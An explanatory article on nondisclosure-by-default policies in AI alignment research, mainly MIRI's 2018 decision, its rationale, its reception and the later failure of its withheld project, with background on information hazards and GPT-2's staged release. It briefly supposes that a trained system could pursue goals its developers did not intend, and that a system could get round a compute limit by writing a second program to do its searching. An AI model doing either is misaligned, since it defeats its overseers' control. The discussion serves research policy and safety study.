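# Nondisclosure-by-default research policies in AI alignment

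## What nondisclosure by default means

AI alignment is the study of how to make AI systems pursue the aims their designers intend, and how to check that they do. Capabilities research, by contrast, aims to make these systems more powerful. Most alignment researchers publish their findings, as scientists in other fields do. Some organizations have instead adopted nondisclosure by default, which means they keep results internal unless someone decides to release them.

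The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, announced a nondisclosure-by-default policy in November 2018, when it worked mainly on alignment theory. Conjecture, an alignment company founded in London in 2022, published a secrecy policy that July. Frontier laboratories, companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind that build the most capable general-purpose models, publish a good deal of safety research but withhold much else for commercial, security and safety reasons.

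### Where the burden of proof lies

MIRI used the phrase "nondisclosed-by-default". Nate Soares, who wrote the 2018 announcement with colleagues, explained that most results would stay internal "unless there is an explicit decision to release those results". That decision would usually be based on a specific safety benefit that staff expected from the release. Soares acknowledged that people naturally expect a nonprofit to do good by publishing.

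Under nondisclosure by default, a result stays private unless someone makes the case for releasing it. This includes results that no one has examined and results whose dangers the staff cannot agree on. An organization could follow the rule and still release nine results in ten, provided that someone made the case for each. Because withholding a result requires no decision, there may be no written reason for it. An outsider who learns that MIRI did not publish something therefore cannot infer that anyone at MIRI judged it dangerous.

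The main argument for nondisclosure by default is that an organization can publish a secret result later but cannot make a published one secret again. Nonlinear, an incubator for projects concerned with the long-run future, included this point in its summaries of writing on the subject. When the danger is uncertain, waiting keeps both options open, but other researchers cannot build on the result in the meantime.

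In most of science, the default is to publish. A researcher who finishes a paper submits it, and anyone who wants to stop it has to say why. OpenAI started with this default. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) recounts that at its founding in 2015, OpenAI said it would encourage its researchers to publish code and would share any patents with the world. A default of publication can leave room for caution. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) proposes that technical papers on alignment include a short assessment of whether the technique makes it easier for malicious or irresponsible people to misuse AI. The author would then have to look for objections, but would still publish the paper if there were none.

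Researchers can also publish a piece of work and withhold one item from it. For example, *Dialectics of Alignment*, a June 2026 paper on making language models answer harmful requests safely, sets out its method and uses models and datasets that anyone can download. The method involves add-on weights (numbers that adjust an existing model's behaviour) that produce unsafe output. The paper's authors state that they withheld these weights to avoid making harmful capabilities easier to obtain.

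In a staged release, a developer withholds part of its work at first and publishes it in steps. The best-known example is GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI trained to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of internet text. The full version had 1.5 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. In *Better language models and their implications* (February 2019), OpenAI announced that it would not release this version, its dataset or its training code, because it feared that people would use the model to generate deceptive, biased or abusive language at scale. It did release a technical paper and a much smaller model, about 8% of the size of the full one according to MIT Technology Review. OpenAI called the decision an experiment and acknowledged that some researchers could reproduce the work, but it hoped to limit how many organizations did so at first and to give the field time to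 discuss the implications of such systems.

OpenAI's February announcement gave no release schedule, only a promise to discuss the strategy again in six months. In May, OpenAI released a version with 345 million parameters and began sharing the larger ones with selected partners. It released a version with 774 million parameters in August. By then, according to OpenAI's *GPT-2 6-month follow-up*, the company had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and four research organizations were studying the unreleased full model for it. One of them, Cornell University, asked people to rate the credibility of the model's text on a ten-point scale. The full model scored 6.91 and the August model 6.72. This small difference made OpenAI more inclined to release the full model, and it did so in November. OpenAI's *GPT-2 1.5B release* reported no strong evidence of misuse so far but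 acknowledged that the company could not know of every threat. Other developers had already released larger models by then.

OpenAI published the ideas behind GPT-2 when it announced the model, but delayed releasing the full model, which the public knew existed. MIRI's policy is broader because it withholds the ideas themselves by default.

### Information hazards

The usual justification for withholding ideas is the concept of an information hazard. In *Information Hazards*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2011) defined this as a risk that arises from the spread, or potential spread, of "(true) information that may cause harm or enable some agent to cause harm". The restriction to true information matters because, although falsehoods also do harm, explaining why people should not spread them requires no special theory.

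Bostrom sorted these hazards in two ways, first by the form in which the information travels. A data hazard lies in specifics, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen. An idea hazard needs no such detail. For example, the idea of using a fission reaction to make a bomb may be all the guidance a well-prepared developer needs. Drawing attention to something already public can create an attention hazard. A template hazard arises when somebody copies an example, a signalling hazard when communicating reveals something about the communicator, and an evocation hazard when a vivid presentation triggers a harmful state of mind.

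Bostrom's other scheme sorts hazards by the harm that results. Its six groups are risks from adversaries, risks to social organization and markets, risks from irrationality and error, risks to valuable states and activities, risks from information technology systems, and risks from development. The last group bears most directly on alignment. A development hazard exists when progress in some field of knowledge leads to greater technological or economic power, and that power has bad consequences regardless of who is competing with whom. Bostrom's example is early twentieth-century physics, which physicists pursued largely for the joy of discovery and which laid the groundwork for nuclear weapons. His table has a separate entry for "artificial intelligence hazard", but that term covers threats from a program's cognitive sophistication. An alignment paper that helped someone build a stronger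 AI system would be an idea hazard by its form and a development hazard by its effect.

Bostrom's category is very wide, and even includes a football fan overhearing the score before watching the match. Later writers have divided it differently. According to *Can Knowledge Hurt You?*, Anders Sandberg, a colleague of Bostrom's at Oxford, distinguished "direct" hazards, in which the knowledge itself endangers the person who has it. Alignment researchers mostly use "infohazard" in another sense. Conjecture's *Internal Infohazard Policy* (2022) limits the word to information that would speed up the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system with broadly human-level abilities or better, and explicitly excludes risks to the company's reputation.

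Bostrom catalogued these hazards but did not recommend secrecy. He did not estimate how common or serious the harms are, and wrote that in many cases the best response is to ignore the hazard. Concealment can backfire, because an adversary who notices it may conclude that the hidden idea is valuable. He added that policies to restrict information have often served special interests. Calling a result an information hazard therefore raises questions about how likely and how large the harm is, and what people lose by not knowing the result. Whether publication increases or reduces misuse is also uncertain, since it can help those who guard against misuse as well as those who intend it. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) argued in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* that this balance varies from field to field.

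### Why alignment research can carry a hazard

Developers build a modern AI system by training a neural network, adjusting its parameters until its outputs score well, rather than by designing its inner workings. The finished network performs its task by methods that nobody has written down. Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of alignment research that tries to work out those methods by studying the network. Someone who knew how a network stores a fact or pursues a goal might be able to detect deception in it or remove a dangerous ability. They might also notice which parts of the network work badly and build better ones.

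Something similar has happened on a small scale. Interpretability researchers had described "induction heads", components of a language model that find an earlier occurrence of the current word and predict that the word that followed it will follow again. The designers of H3, a new alternative to the standard language model architecture, used that work to identify an ability their design lacked, and then added it. *Interpretability Externalities Case Study* considered H3 itself unlikely to bring powerful AI much closer, but took the episode as a sign that understanding gained for safety also feeds capabilities. Lawrence Chan, an alignment researcher, replied in a comment that H3 should not change anyone's mind much in either direction.

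Chan had already examined the question at length with Marius Hobbhahn in *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research?* (2023). They observed that most past advances in capabilities came from high-level insight and trial and error, and that the detailed study of particular networks had contributed to very few of them. But they cautioned that if interpretability becomes more useful for both alignment and capabilities as understanding deepens, the lack of harm so far may only mean that the field does not yet understand much. They suggested sharing work with high potential for capabilities with a few trusted people first, and publishing the rest widely.

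The researchers whose opinions they collected disagreed. One favoured publishing almost all interpretability research. Soares wanted a large interpretability community that shared its work freely among its members but not with anyone else. Stephen Casper, then at MIT, pointed out that many techniques for making a network easier to interpret also make it perform worse, which weakens the idea that interpretability and performance always rise together. However, *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, a page from Stanford University, credits sustained study of attention, the mechanism by which a language model relates words to one another, with numerous fundamental improvements to models. The page offers this as a defence of interpretability, but a reader worried about faster progress would count it as evidence that the research is hazardous.

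The debate over nondisclosure has mostly concerned the danger of bringing powerful AI closer, but some writers also worry about misuse. A technique that gives fine control over what a model does helps whoever has the model, and *Misalignment or misuse?* argues that some current alignment techniques plausibly raise the risk of catastrophic misuse for this reason. *The Alignment Community is Unintentionally Building a Censor's Toolkit* (2026) also warns about dual use but rejects a halt to alignment research, arguing that badly aligned systems already do harm and will do more as they gain autonomy.

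### Four motives for silence

Besides preventing harm, an organization may keep a result to itself to protect its researchers' attention. Writing for strangers takes time, and expecting an audience can limit which ideas people let themselves consider. Soares reported that MIRI's staff said they could think more freely in private. This motive doesn't depend on what outsiders would do with the information, so it would apply equally to a harmless theorem.

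A third reason is to protect commercial advantage. Bostrom uses the term "intellectual property hazard" for the risk that another firm obtains what a company knows and so weakens its position. *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* (2026), a study of eleven years of papers from five leading AI conferences, suggests that companies may have become more reluctant to publish work close to a product as AI has grown more profitable, but it did not measure that reluctance.

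Researchers may also want to avoid embarrassment, which is not always a discreditable motive. Bostrom cites a study of the committee that sets American interest rates, which found that members voiced less dissent once they knew that detailed transcripts of their meetings would become public. Working without an audience can thus improve thinking, so this motive overlaps with the concern for focus. But secrecy can also hide weak results from people who would have noticed the weakness.

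Suppose four researchers at an AI company find a way to trace a model's behaviour back to the training examples that produced it. This helps with alignment because developers can find and remove the source of an unwanted behaviour. The method also identifies examples that contribute nothing to training, and the team cuts the cost of training by a fifth by dropping them. The researchers draft a paper, but a year later it has not been published.

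Perhaps the team leader feared that the saving would speed up the development of more powerful systems everywhere. Perhaps the four never finished the draft, because answering referees would have taken months and they had a better idea to pursue. The company's managers may have wanted to keep the saving from their rivals. Or the team may have run the method on the company's own product and turned up data that the company had promised customers not to use.

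Outsiders can't tell these versions apart, because in each case they see nothing. The differences would show only if someone asked what might change the decision. A leader who feared harm would have much less reason to stay silent once another group had published the same result, and might show the draft to trusted alignment researchers in the meantime. Researchers short of time would gladly let someone else write it up. Managers guarding an advantage might accept a reviewer bound to confidentiality, but a company hiding broken promises would resist that most. More than one motive can also apply to the same decision. A cheaper way to train models is both a possible hazard and a trade secret, so a company might keep it secret out of sincere worry about harm, interest in profit, or both, and nondisclosure by default doesn't require anyone to record which motive prevailed.

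### The alignment record

Outsiders can learn about alignment research only from the alignment record: the papers, reports, forum posts, code and reviews that show what researchers have tried and found. Part of this record resembles the literature of any science. For instance, *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) appeared in the journal *Transactions on Machine Learning Research*, with authors from universities, companies and nonprofits. A larger part is on arXiv, a public server where researchers post papers without waiting for peer review. AI companies also publish their own reports, including system cards, which accompany a model and describe its abilities, tests and risks.

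Much of the discussion takes place on the Alignment Forum, a website for technical posts, and on LessWrong, the broader forum linked to it. The LessWrong page on *Information Hazards* lists more than fifty posts, including a 2020 call for an infohazard policy in AI and a 2022 set of privacy principles for alignment research. Scholars cite such material alongside formal papers. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) cites blog posts from two research nonprofits, METR and Redwood Research, as well as preprints, a workshop report from a university institute and conference proceedings.

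Alignment has few textbooks, so it depends on this scattered material more than an older field would. A newcomer has to piece together earlier findings from posts and preprints, while a newcomer to chemistry can look them up. If nobody has reported that an approach failed, the newcomer to alignment may spend a year finding out. Some results have no obvious venue even when researchers want to share them. Soares complained that no venue in AI would take a paper that reported only that its authors had become less confused about something.

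Even published work can be incomplete. *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* found that 27% of the papers it examined used open datasets but did not share their code, which makes their results hard to check. Readers of those papers at least know that the experiments were run and that the code is missing. When an organization keeps a whole line of work internal, outside researchers cannot tell from the public record whether anyone has tried it.

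## MIRI's 2018 decision and its reasons

On 22 November 2018, MIRI announced that it would keep most new results internal by default, in a post that also introduced new research and invited software engineers to apply for jobs. Nate Soares, then MIRI's executive director, gave several reasons for the policy, but cautioned that he was describing what he believed and "not necessarily why" he believed it. He did not claim that any rational person in his place would choose the same policy.

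MIRI still published some of its work under the rule. In its older program, Agent Foundations, researchers studied how to describe mathematically a reasoner that is part of the world it reasons about. MIRI's *November 2018 Newsletter* (2018), sent four days after the announcement, linked to several new posts on decision theory and to the completed "Embedded Agency" series, an introduction to the program. MIRI's fundraising appeal that season also listed two forthcoming papers. MIRI mainly withheld a newer set of projects, in which mathematicians and programmers looked for an alternative to the methods developers use to train neural networks. They wanted systems whose workings people could understand from the start.

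Individual researchers could also arrange exceptions. When Evan Hubinger moved to MIRI from an internship at OpenAI, he and MIRI agreed that his research would be public by default. In *What I'll be doing at MIRI*, he explained that he wanted to collaborate with other alignment groups and with machine-learning researchers, though he would still check each result for possible harm. One commenter replied that MIRI should publish a project without any bureaucracy if everyone involved thought it should obviously be public, but warned that researchers who are used to publishing tend to judge their own work safe too quickly.

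### Secrecy before 2018

An outside reviewer of AI safety charities wrote in 2018 that MIRI had decided against publishing something for similar reasons at least once before, in 2010. As far as the reviewer knew, MIRI had never released it and might have forgotten about it.

In other cases, MIRI checked a result for danger and then published it. One such result was logical induction, a method of assigning probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved or refuted. Someone who has not calculated the trillionth digit of pi might give each possible digit one chance in ten. Logical induction describes how a reasoner can improve such estimates given more time to compute. Anna Salamon, a MIRI board member whom Soares quoted in the announcement, recalled that MIRI "tried paranoidly" to make sure the work wasn't dangerous before releasing it. She noted that it contained only a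 moderate amount of mathematics and no practical engineering. MIRI had done something similar with timeless decision theory, a proposal about how to choose when others can predict your choice. Salamon considered that an even more extreme example.

In April 2017, MIRI announced in *2017 Updates and Strategy* that it would keep its exploratory research private until at least late 2017. Its staff had come to think that AGI might arrive sooner than they had expected, and they wanted to explore new directions but did not know whether the results would also help capabilities research. Keeping the work private was meant to avoid bringing AGI slightly closer and to spare researchers from weighing the risks of each new result. MIRI planned to review the arrangement that autumn. Soares also expected fewer new public results. He had rated MIRI's 2016 progress on logical uncertainty and a related topic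 5 on a five-point scale, and he predicted a 2 for 2017.

MIRI also thought that companies building AGI would need to keep secrets. MIRI (2017), its fundraising post that December, listed the qualities it wanted in a project that built the first AGI, including "research closure" and strong operational security, meaning protection against leaks and spying. MIRI believed that no existing project had all the qualities on its list. It planned to share its own insights with leading developers, so at this stage it expected at least some outsiders to see its findings.

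Some of the secrecy applied between colleagues. *My experience at and around MIRI and CFAR*, a memoir by a researcher who worked at MIRI from 2015 to 2017, led to a public discussion of a rule that researchers should not ask one another what they were working on. A critic pointed out that the rule concealed only who had a secret project, and that knowing this would hardly help anyone build AI. Researchers could instead have said they were working on something secret without describing it.

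The November 2018 policy extended an existing practice. MIRI had previously kept particular results and one exploratory program private, and had set a time to review that program. The new policy made secrecy the default for most of its research, and Soares gave no review date.

### Deconfusion and half-formed ideas

Soares's first reason was haste. He considered AGI a likely cause of catastrophe, especially if developers built it by methods they could not interpret, and he did not know how much time remained. His argument for secrecy also depended on his belief that more readers would not speed up this kind of research very much, since people in a hurry often want all the help they can get. He thought researchers had to resolve some confusions before they could approach others, and that small groups had often made the important conceptual advances in science.

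Soares called the aim of MIRI's research deconfusion, by which he meant enabling people to "think about a given topic without continuously accidentally spouting nonsense". One of his examples was infinity. A ten-year-old who learns that 8 plus infinity is still infinity may subtract infinity from both sides and conclude that 8 equals zero. Even the best mathematicians of 1700, he wrote, were confused about infinity. Georg Cantor and others later developed precise concepts that students can now learn without having Cantor's ability.

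MIRI hoped to bring similar clarity to ideas such as "optimization" and "aiming" an AI system at a task. Soares admitted that if pressed to explain these words, he would have to be careful not to talk nonsense.

Soares used the history of electromagnetism to explain why readers could wait for this unfinished work. Michael Faraday discovered many electromagnetic phenomena in the nineteenth century, guided by an intuition that he could convey only through hundreds of pages of notes and diagrams. James Clerk Maxwell read Faraday's work and expressed it in a few equations. Soares said that MIRI's research at the time was, at best, like Faraday's journal. He argued that most scientists could skip the journal and wait for the equations, and that people interested in alignment could likewise wait until MIRI understood its ideas better. He had often found that readers of MIRI's papers misunderstood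 the purpose of the research, and he concluded that they were not gaining much from it anyway.

However, Maxwell could write his equations only because Faraday had published his experiments in a long series of papers. If Faraday had waited until he could state his theory mathematically, Maxwell would have had much less to start from. Rough work that most scientists can't use can therefore be essential to one of them. Soares cited MIRI's past conceptual progress as a reason to think its own staff could clarify their ideas, but the right person to do it might have been working somewhere else.

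Soares also wanted to save the time that researchers spend explaining their work. A year and a half earlier, in the April 2017 update, MIRI had acknowledged that writing for outsiders takes time, but said that the benefits of the papers and of the writing process itself often outweighed this. Soares's own account of logical induction supports the earlier view, because he wrote that its authors became less confused as they wrote the paper. If writing helps researchers think, a policy that discourages it may slow them down even when outsiders learn nothing from the result. MIRI's staff could have written for one another instead, but this would have used up some of the time they hoped to save.

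### Interval arithmetic and probability theory

Soares's other main concern was that deconfusion might help people build more powerful AI. He explained the uncertainty with two analogies from mathematics.

The first was interval arithmetic. Computers store many numbers only approximately, and small errors can build up during a long calculation. In interval arithmetic, the programmer supplies a lower and an upper bound for each number. Given a quantity between 2 and 2.1, for example, the computer returns bounds of about 1.41 and 1.45 for its square root, and the true answer must lie between them. The method takes careful thought to work out, but it doesn't make calculations faster. It only ensures that the error is no larger than the user assumed. If MIRI's discoveries were like this, they would make AI safer without making it more powerful. Soares wrote that MIRI should then distribute them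 as widely as possible, so that capabilities researchers would adopt them.

His second analogy was probability theory. Probability theory alone can't sort photographs of cats from other photographs, and a programmer can build a network that sorts them without thinking much about probability. But the people who developed machine learning relied heavily on probability and statistics, and researchers still use them to understand their algorithms. A theory of alignment might similarly suggest new ways to build powerful AI. In that case, Soares thought it was much less clear whether wide publication would do good, though he did not say it would do more harm than good.

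He favoured caution and "potentially very long delays" because he believed MIRI could not predict which kind of discovery it would make. He acknowledged that the danger mattered less if AGI was close. His own example shows how long a delay might have to be. Mathematicians laid the foundations of probability theory in the seventeenth century, about three hundred years before anyone used it in machine learning. Someone who had held back the early results for a decade to look for dangerous applications would have found none in machine learning. Waiting a few years therefore reveals little about such distant consequences, while waiting several decades might keep the results from developers until it was too late to use them.

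The choice between the two analogies depends partly on the research. MIRI's new projects sought a foundation for optimization that would apply as broadly as gradient descent, the procedure developers use to adjust a neural network's parameters. Soares said that MIRI was not trying to beat existing methods on speed or ease of use. Even so, a new general method for building AI systems seems more likely to help capabilities research than logical induction, an abstract theory of how to assign probabilities to mathematical statements, so his concern is more plausible for the new projects. He did not estimate the likelihood or size of the harm, so readers could not compare it with the benefits of publication.

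This concern is also in tension with the claim that MIRI's ideas were too unfinished to help anyone. An engineer who gets nothing from a rough note cannot use it to build a stronger system. Someone able to develop the note might apply it to safety or to capabilities. The concern and the claim could still both be true at different times, since an idea that nobody can use today might become dangerous after years of development.

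MIRI could reply that far more people work on capabilities than on alignment, so a skilled reader would be more likely to use the idea to build powerful AI. That would be a good reason to keep it off the public internet, but a weaker reason to keep it from trusted alignment researchers elsewhere, who were most likely to benefit from it. Soares did not rule out sharing particular findings with other closed safety groups, but he accepted that the policy would make it harder to collaborate with outsiders working on the same confusions, which he called "a real cost".

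### Thinking in closed rooms

Soares believed that the fear of causing harm was already affecting MIRI's researchers before they had anything to publish. They knew that an alignment idea might also advance AI capabilities, and checking for this took a lot of thought, so many of them avoided whole areas of research they had not yet checked. Soares suspected that these areas might contain most of the insights MIRI was looking for.

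Under the new policy, researchers could discuss an idea with colleagues without first proving it harmless, and consider its dangers only if someone wanted to release it. Soares reported that this had helped even when the fears later turned out to be silly.

MIRI had tried this on a small scale, with research retreats and designated rooms where everyone understood that nobody would share the ideas outside, except perhaps after a tedious approval process and with the active support of everyone involved. Researchers, including Soares, reported that they could think more freely there and that their brainstorming covered more ground. Soares wrote that MIRI had "empirically observed" this effect.

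The evidence is weak. Soares did not say how many people took part or how many disagreed. He described no comparison with a retreat where participants could share their ideas afterwards, so the benefit may have come from spending several days away from ordinary work. The researchers also knew what the closed rooms were for, and some probably expected them to help. Most importantly, they reported how freely they had thought, not whether their ideas were better, and a group that brainstorms more widely can simply make more mistakes.

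The retreats are also limited evidence for an organization-wide policy. They took place while MIRI was still publishing much of its work, which suggests that it could have kept early discussions private and then published finished results by default. Soares might have answered that researchers would hold back if they expected their ideas to become public eventually. That is plausible, but the reports he cited cannot show whether a promise of temporary privacy would have been enough.

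He also thought that privacy helped researchers concentrate, though he did not consider this a major reason on its own. He noted that early scientific work often came from isolated people, and that many startup founders said they had benefited from working in secret. These examples have a similar weakness, because people are more likely to tell stories about isolated scientists who succeeded than about those who spent years on an error that a colleague would have noticed.

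### How long the secrecy should last

Most of these reasons justify only delaying disclosure. Once a researcher has clarified a rough idea, it is no longer too confused to share. A shortage of time may explain why nobody has written a paper, but it does not prevent MIRI from showing its notes to an interested visitor. A promise to keep a discussion private can end when the participants agree to end it.

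Urgency eventually becomes a reason to publish, because MIRI's research could make AGI safer only if the people building AGI learned about it in time. Soares accepted that useful findings would have to leave MIRI at some point, but he wanted to decide later what to release because he expected MIRI to understand its results better by then. He also recognized that waiting longer would leave others less time to build on a result and make it more likely that someone else would spend effort discovering it independently.

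Only the possible danger to the world could justify keeping a result secret indefinitely, and MIRI would have needed to reassess that danger as the field changed. With no fixed date for reassessment, a result withheld as a temporary precaution could stay secret because no one reviewed it, as may have happened to the result MIRI withheld in 2010.

### The costs MIRI accepted

Soares listed five disadvantages of the policy:

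- MIRI would find it harder to attract new researchers and judge their ability.
- Researchers elsewhere would make slower progress without MIRI's latest insights.
- MIRI would receive fewer ideas and less criticism from outsiders.
- Donors would find it harder to tell whether the work deserved their money.
- Keeping secrets would create practical work and strain relationships.

Soares expected these drawbacks to be substantial. MIRI planned to offset some of the damage to recruitment, and he advertised four-and-a-half-day workshops where computer scientists could discuss AI risk and MIRI could look for potential employees. MIRI also ran a summer program, which had taken thirty fellows that year. Soares was not very worried about slowing outside researchers, because he doubted they were gaining much from MIRI's early ideas. He thought MIRI would probably bear the other three drawbacks in full.

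The same drawbacks had kept MIRI from adopting the policy years earlier, when it did more outreach and had less money. By 2018, other organizations were explaining AI risk to the public and to machine-learning researchers, and MIRI's finances had improved. Soares judged that MIRI could now accept being less visible.

Losing much of its outside criticism was especially serious for this kind of research because MIRI's researchers had few other ways to find out that they were wrong. A researcher who believes that a concept has become clearer may have no practical way to test that belief. Soares said that outsiders would have to recognize deconfusion mostly through abstract arguments, with little support from practical demonstrations. He expected the new projects to provide clearer feedback because they involved writing software, though a program that runs correctly can still rest on a confused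 idea.

### First reactions

Axios' *Breaking with tradition, AI research group goes radio silent* (2018) treated the decision as a break with the habits of computer science and called it the most extreme reaction yet to worries about publishing dangerous research. Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, told Axios that the step was useful, if only because the community would learn what happened when an organization tried it. Outsiders could learn this, however, only if MIRI later told them how the secret research had gone. OpenAI had said in its charter that it expected safety and security concerns to reduce its own publishing in future.

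Rob Bensinger's *On MIRI's new research directions* (2018) linked to the announcement on LessWrong the day it appeared. Eight people commented, and several sympathized with the policy. Ben Pace found the argument about concentration persuasive. He quoted the mathematician Alexander Grothendieck, who believed three years of working alone had taught him to pursue his own questions without relying on other people's opinions. Pace thought secrecy by default was "a very bad strategy" for building up the field of alignment, but he accepted it because MIRI had chosen to concentrate on its own research. David Manheim recognized the problem of self-censorship from biosecurity, where people avoid discussing in public how to prevent certain attacks for fear of giving someone the idea. He agreed that keeping private thoughts separate from public discussion was a real burden.

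Donald Hobson argued that a student who might join MIRI in five years would want to read its current work, both to learn the subject and to find out whether they were suited to it. He agreed that MIRI should not broadcast its discussions, but suggested that it post rough notes once it understood a topic well enough to be confident that they were safe. He expected dedicated readers to study the notes even if nobody had time to turn them into a paper, so his proposal would have addressed the concern about writing time.

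A commenter using the name TurnTrout was planning a dissertation on how to limit what an AI system tries to do. He understood the reasons for the policy and thought it might be beneficial, but he worried that he might spend years reproducing insights MIRI already had. Soares had mentioned duplicated work as a general risk.

John Maxwell, another commenter, favoured several independent safety teams. He cited an account of NASA assigning the same software task to three teams, on the theory that they were unlikely to make the same mistake in the same place. Secrecy might help teams stay independent at first, but someone must eventually compare their work to find the mistakes, which is impossible if each team keeps its results to itself.

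Maxwell also criticized MIRI's researchers for using "optimization" in two senses. Sometimes they meant finding the highest or lowest value of a mathematical function, and sometimes an agent changing its surroundings to suit its preferences. He thought the two processes had little in common and that MIRI was confusing itself by using one word for both. Whether or not he was right, this was the kind of conceptual problem MIRI hoped to solve, and he could raise it because Soares had discussed optimization in public.

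## What MIRI withheld and what became of it

MIRI's 2018 announcement outlined the research it was withholding, and its staff added a few details in later updates and online discussions. Outsiders can learn from these sources what kind of AI system MIRI hoped to make possible and which programming tools it used, but not how such a system would have worked.

### An alternative to gradient descent

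The hidden projects grew out of separate ideas from Soares, Benya Fallenstein and MIRI co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky. According to *2018 Update* (Soares, 2018), Fallenstein had begun a forerunner in about 2015, when nobody knew whether her intuitions would lead anywhere. The projects were MIRI's main focus from 2017 to 2020.

The most ambitious aim was to find a new foundation for optimization, the search for whatever scores best by some measure, as an alternative to gradient descent. In gradient descent, developers measure a network's error on some examples, calculate which small change to each parameter would reduce it, make those changes and repeat, often many thousands of times. They choose the measure of error, but not the goals the trained network may pursue. Soares compared this with human evolution, in which natural selection favoured genes that spread, yet produced people who like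 ice cream and use birth control. He feared that gradient descent might likewise produce a powerful system whose goals differed from those its developers trained it to pursue.

Soares admitted that many ways of looking for an alternative were "shallow, foolish, or otherwise doomed" but thought MIRI's had a chance. He did not say what the new procedure would search through, how it would find improvements, or what would keep the results understandable.

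A related aim was to find parts of cognition that could be made transparent. In the early decades of AI, programmers wrote down symbols and rules, such as "a canary is a bird". These programs were easy to read but did badly at tasks that nobody could spell out, such as recognizing a face. A neural network's knowledge of canaries is spread across many numbers, none of which means anything alone. Soares didn't want to return to hand-written symbols, but he also didn't want to ignore the kind of processing that neural networks do. MIRI was presumably looking for something between the two, but he did not say which parts of cognition it was studying.

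The researchers also planned experiments in computational environments, which are small simulated worlds in which a program acts. An example is a grid where the program has to reach a goal without breaking a vase in its way. MIRI wanted to use such environments to study alignment problems "deeper" than any researchers had tried to study this way before. Soares did not name the problems, but he gave job applicants an example of a question the research might illuminate, which was whether there is a loophole-free way to limit how much optimization goes on inside an optimizer. A simple limit on computing time might fail if the system could write a second program to do the searching.

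MIRI revealed most about its tools. It wrote much of its code in Haskell, a language in which programmers build software from functions that, like those in mathematics, always return the same output for the same input. Before a Haskell program runs, the compiler checks the type of every expression, such as whether it is a number or a piece of text. Type theory is the mathematical study of these classifications. In its stronger forms, a programmer can declare that a function returns a list of exactly five numbers, and the compiler will reject any version that might return four. Types can also express theorems, and a program of the right type then amounts to a proof. These tools suit people who want to know how a system will behave before they run it, whereas developers of neural networks mostly find out by testing.

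In 2018 MIRI hired Edward Kmett, a well-known Haskell programmer who wanted to develop programming languages that were fast and allowed strong mathematical guarantees. Kmett said he worked "around the edges" of MIRI's goals, removing obstacles in neighbouring areas of research, so his interests are only an indirect guide to the main projects. Buck Shlegeris, who worked directly on the undisclosed research, was no more specific. In a public question-and-answer session in November 2019, *I'm Buck Shlegeris, I do research and outreach at MIRI, AMA*, he described his technical work as thinking about various kinds of mathematics and "implementing things related to the math".

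A programmer could use Haskell and type theory to build almost anything, so these clues do not identify the algorithm. An outside researcher who wanted to repeat MIRI's work would have had to reinvent most of it.

### From steady progress to failure

MIRI reported to its donors on the hidden research every year. In its review of 2018, it described progress as "steady and significant" but much slower than it wanted, partly because of the usual difficulties of developing software. It remained excited about the projects and wanted to hire more people to speed them up.

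By December 2019 MIRI had hired eight researchers and engineers in two years. A ninth was due to start in February, which would bring the research team to twenty, and MIRI hoped to add about ten more by the end of 2021. In its fundraising post that month, MIRI (2019) quoted Soares as having "a sense of steady progress", although the work had gone more slowly than he expected. He said he felt less confused each week. He and his colleagues would stare at a difficulty for hours, realize they had been thinking about it wrongly, and come away understanding it better.

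To illustrate this, Soares imagined the team noticing that three apparently unrelated problems all required order theory, the mathematics of rankings in which some pairs may not be comparable. On a family tree, for example, a grandmother comes before her grandson, but neither of two cousins comes before the other. Soares did not name the problems, and he offered the example only as "something along those lines". He was disappointed that he had spent so much time clearing up his own confusions, but he expected exciting results before long.

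A year later, in its strategy update of December 2020, MIRI (2020) quoted Soares's judgement that the project had "largely failed", by which he meant that neither he nor Yudkowsky believed in it enough to keep it as their main effort. Some of the staff who had worked on it were leaving MIRI, while others were trying to rescue it or had moved on to different experiments. Soares still had some hope for the underlying theory.

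MIRI spent just over $3.75 million in 2018 and about $6 million in 2019, and expected to spend slightly more than $7.4 million in 2020. The total of roughly $17 million covered the whole organization, including its other research, its workshops and, in 2020, the cost of moving staff out of Berkeley during the pandemic. MIRI did not say how much went to the hidden projects, so the total is only an upper limit on their cost over those three years.

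Soares gave up on the work partly because he thought it was moving too slowly to finish before somebody built AGI. A group that expected AGI in a hundred years might have continued after seeing the same results. MIRI still thought it might use some of the researchers' theories and insights in later plans.

The 2018 and 2019 reports were a poor guide to what followed. Soares had not hidden his disappointment, but his main evidence of progress was that he felt less confused, and that feeling grew even though the results he was waiting for did not come. Perhaps he was becoming less confused, but too slowly, or perhaps he was improving ideas that could never have produced those results. A mathematician outside MIRI who had seen the ideas might have had a view on which explanation was right.

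### Three possible causes

Soares was unsure whether the project had failed because MIRI carried it out badly, because the subject was inherently difficult, or because the underlying theory was flawed. Each explanation would have had different implications for other alignment researchers.

If MIRI had a good idea but carried it out badly, another team could try again, and would want to know which experiments MIRI had run, which it had never got round to and what had gone wrong with the software. If the subject was very hard, a second team of similar size would probably get stuck too. It might do better to take one small part of the problem, and a record of how far MIRI got would help it choose. If the theory was flawed, anyone with similar ideas would have reason to drop them, or at least to look for a way round the flaw. The flaw might also have been evidence about whether a transparent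 alternative to gradient descent is possible.

Outsiders can't tell which explanation is right, because a badly run project, a hard problem and a wrong theory can all lead to several years of hiring and hopeful reports followed by disappointment. To tell them apart, they would need to see the work itself, which might contain a step in the theory that did not follow, or a program that did not do what the theory required. Partial results on well-defined problems, with the later ones taking longer and longer, would suggest that the subject was hard. Soares had access to all of this and still could not decide, so publication might not have settled the matter. But people with other training, who were less attached to the theory than its inventors, could have looked for the mistake.

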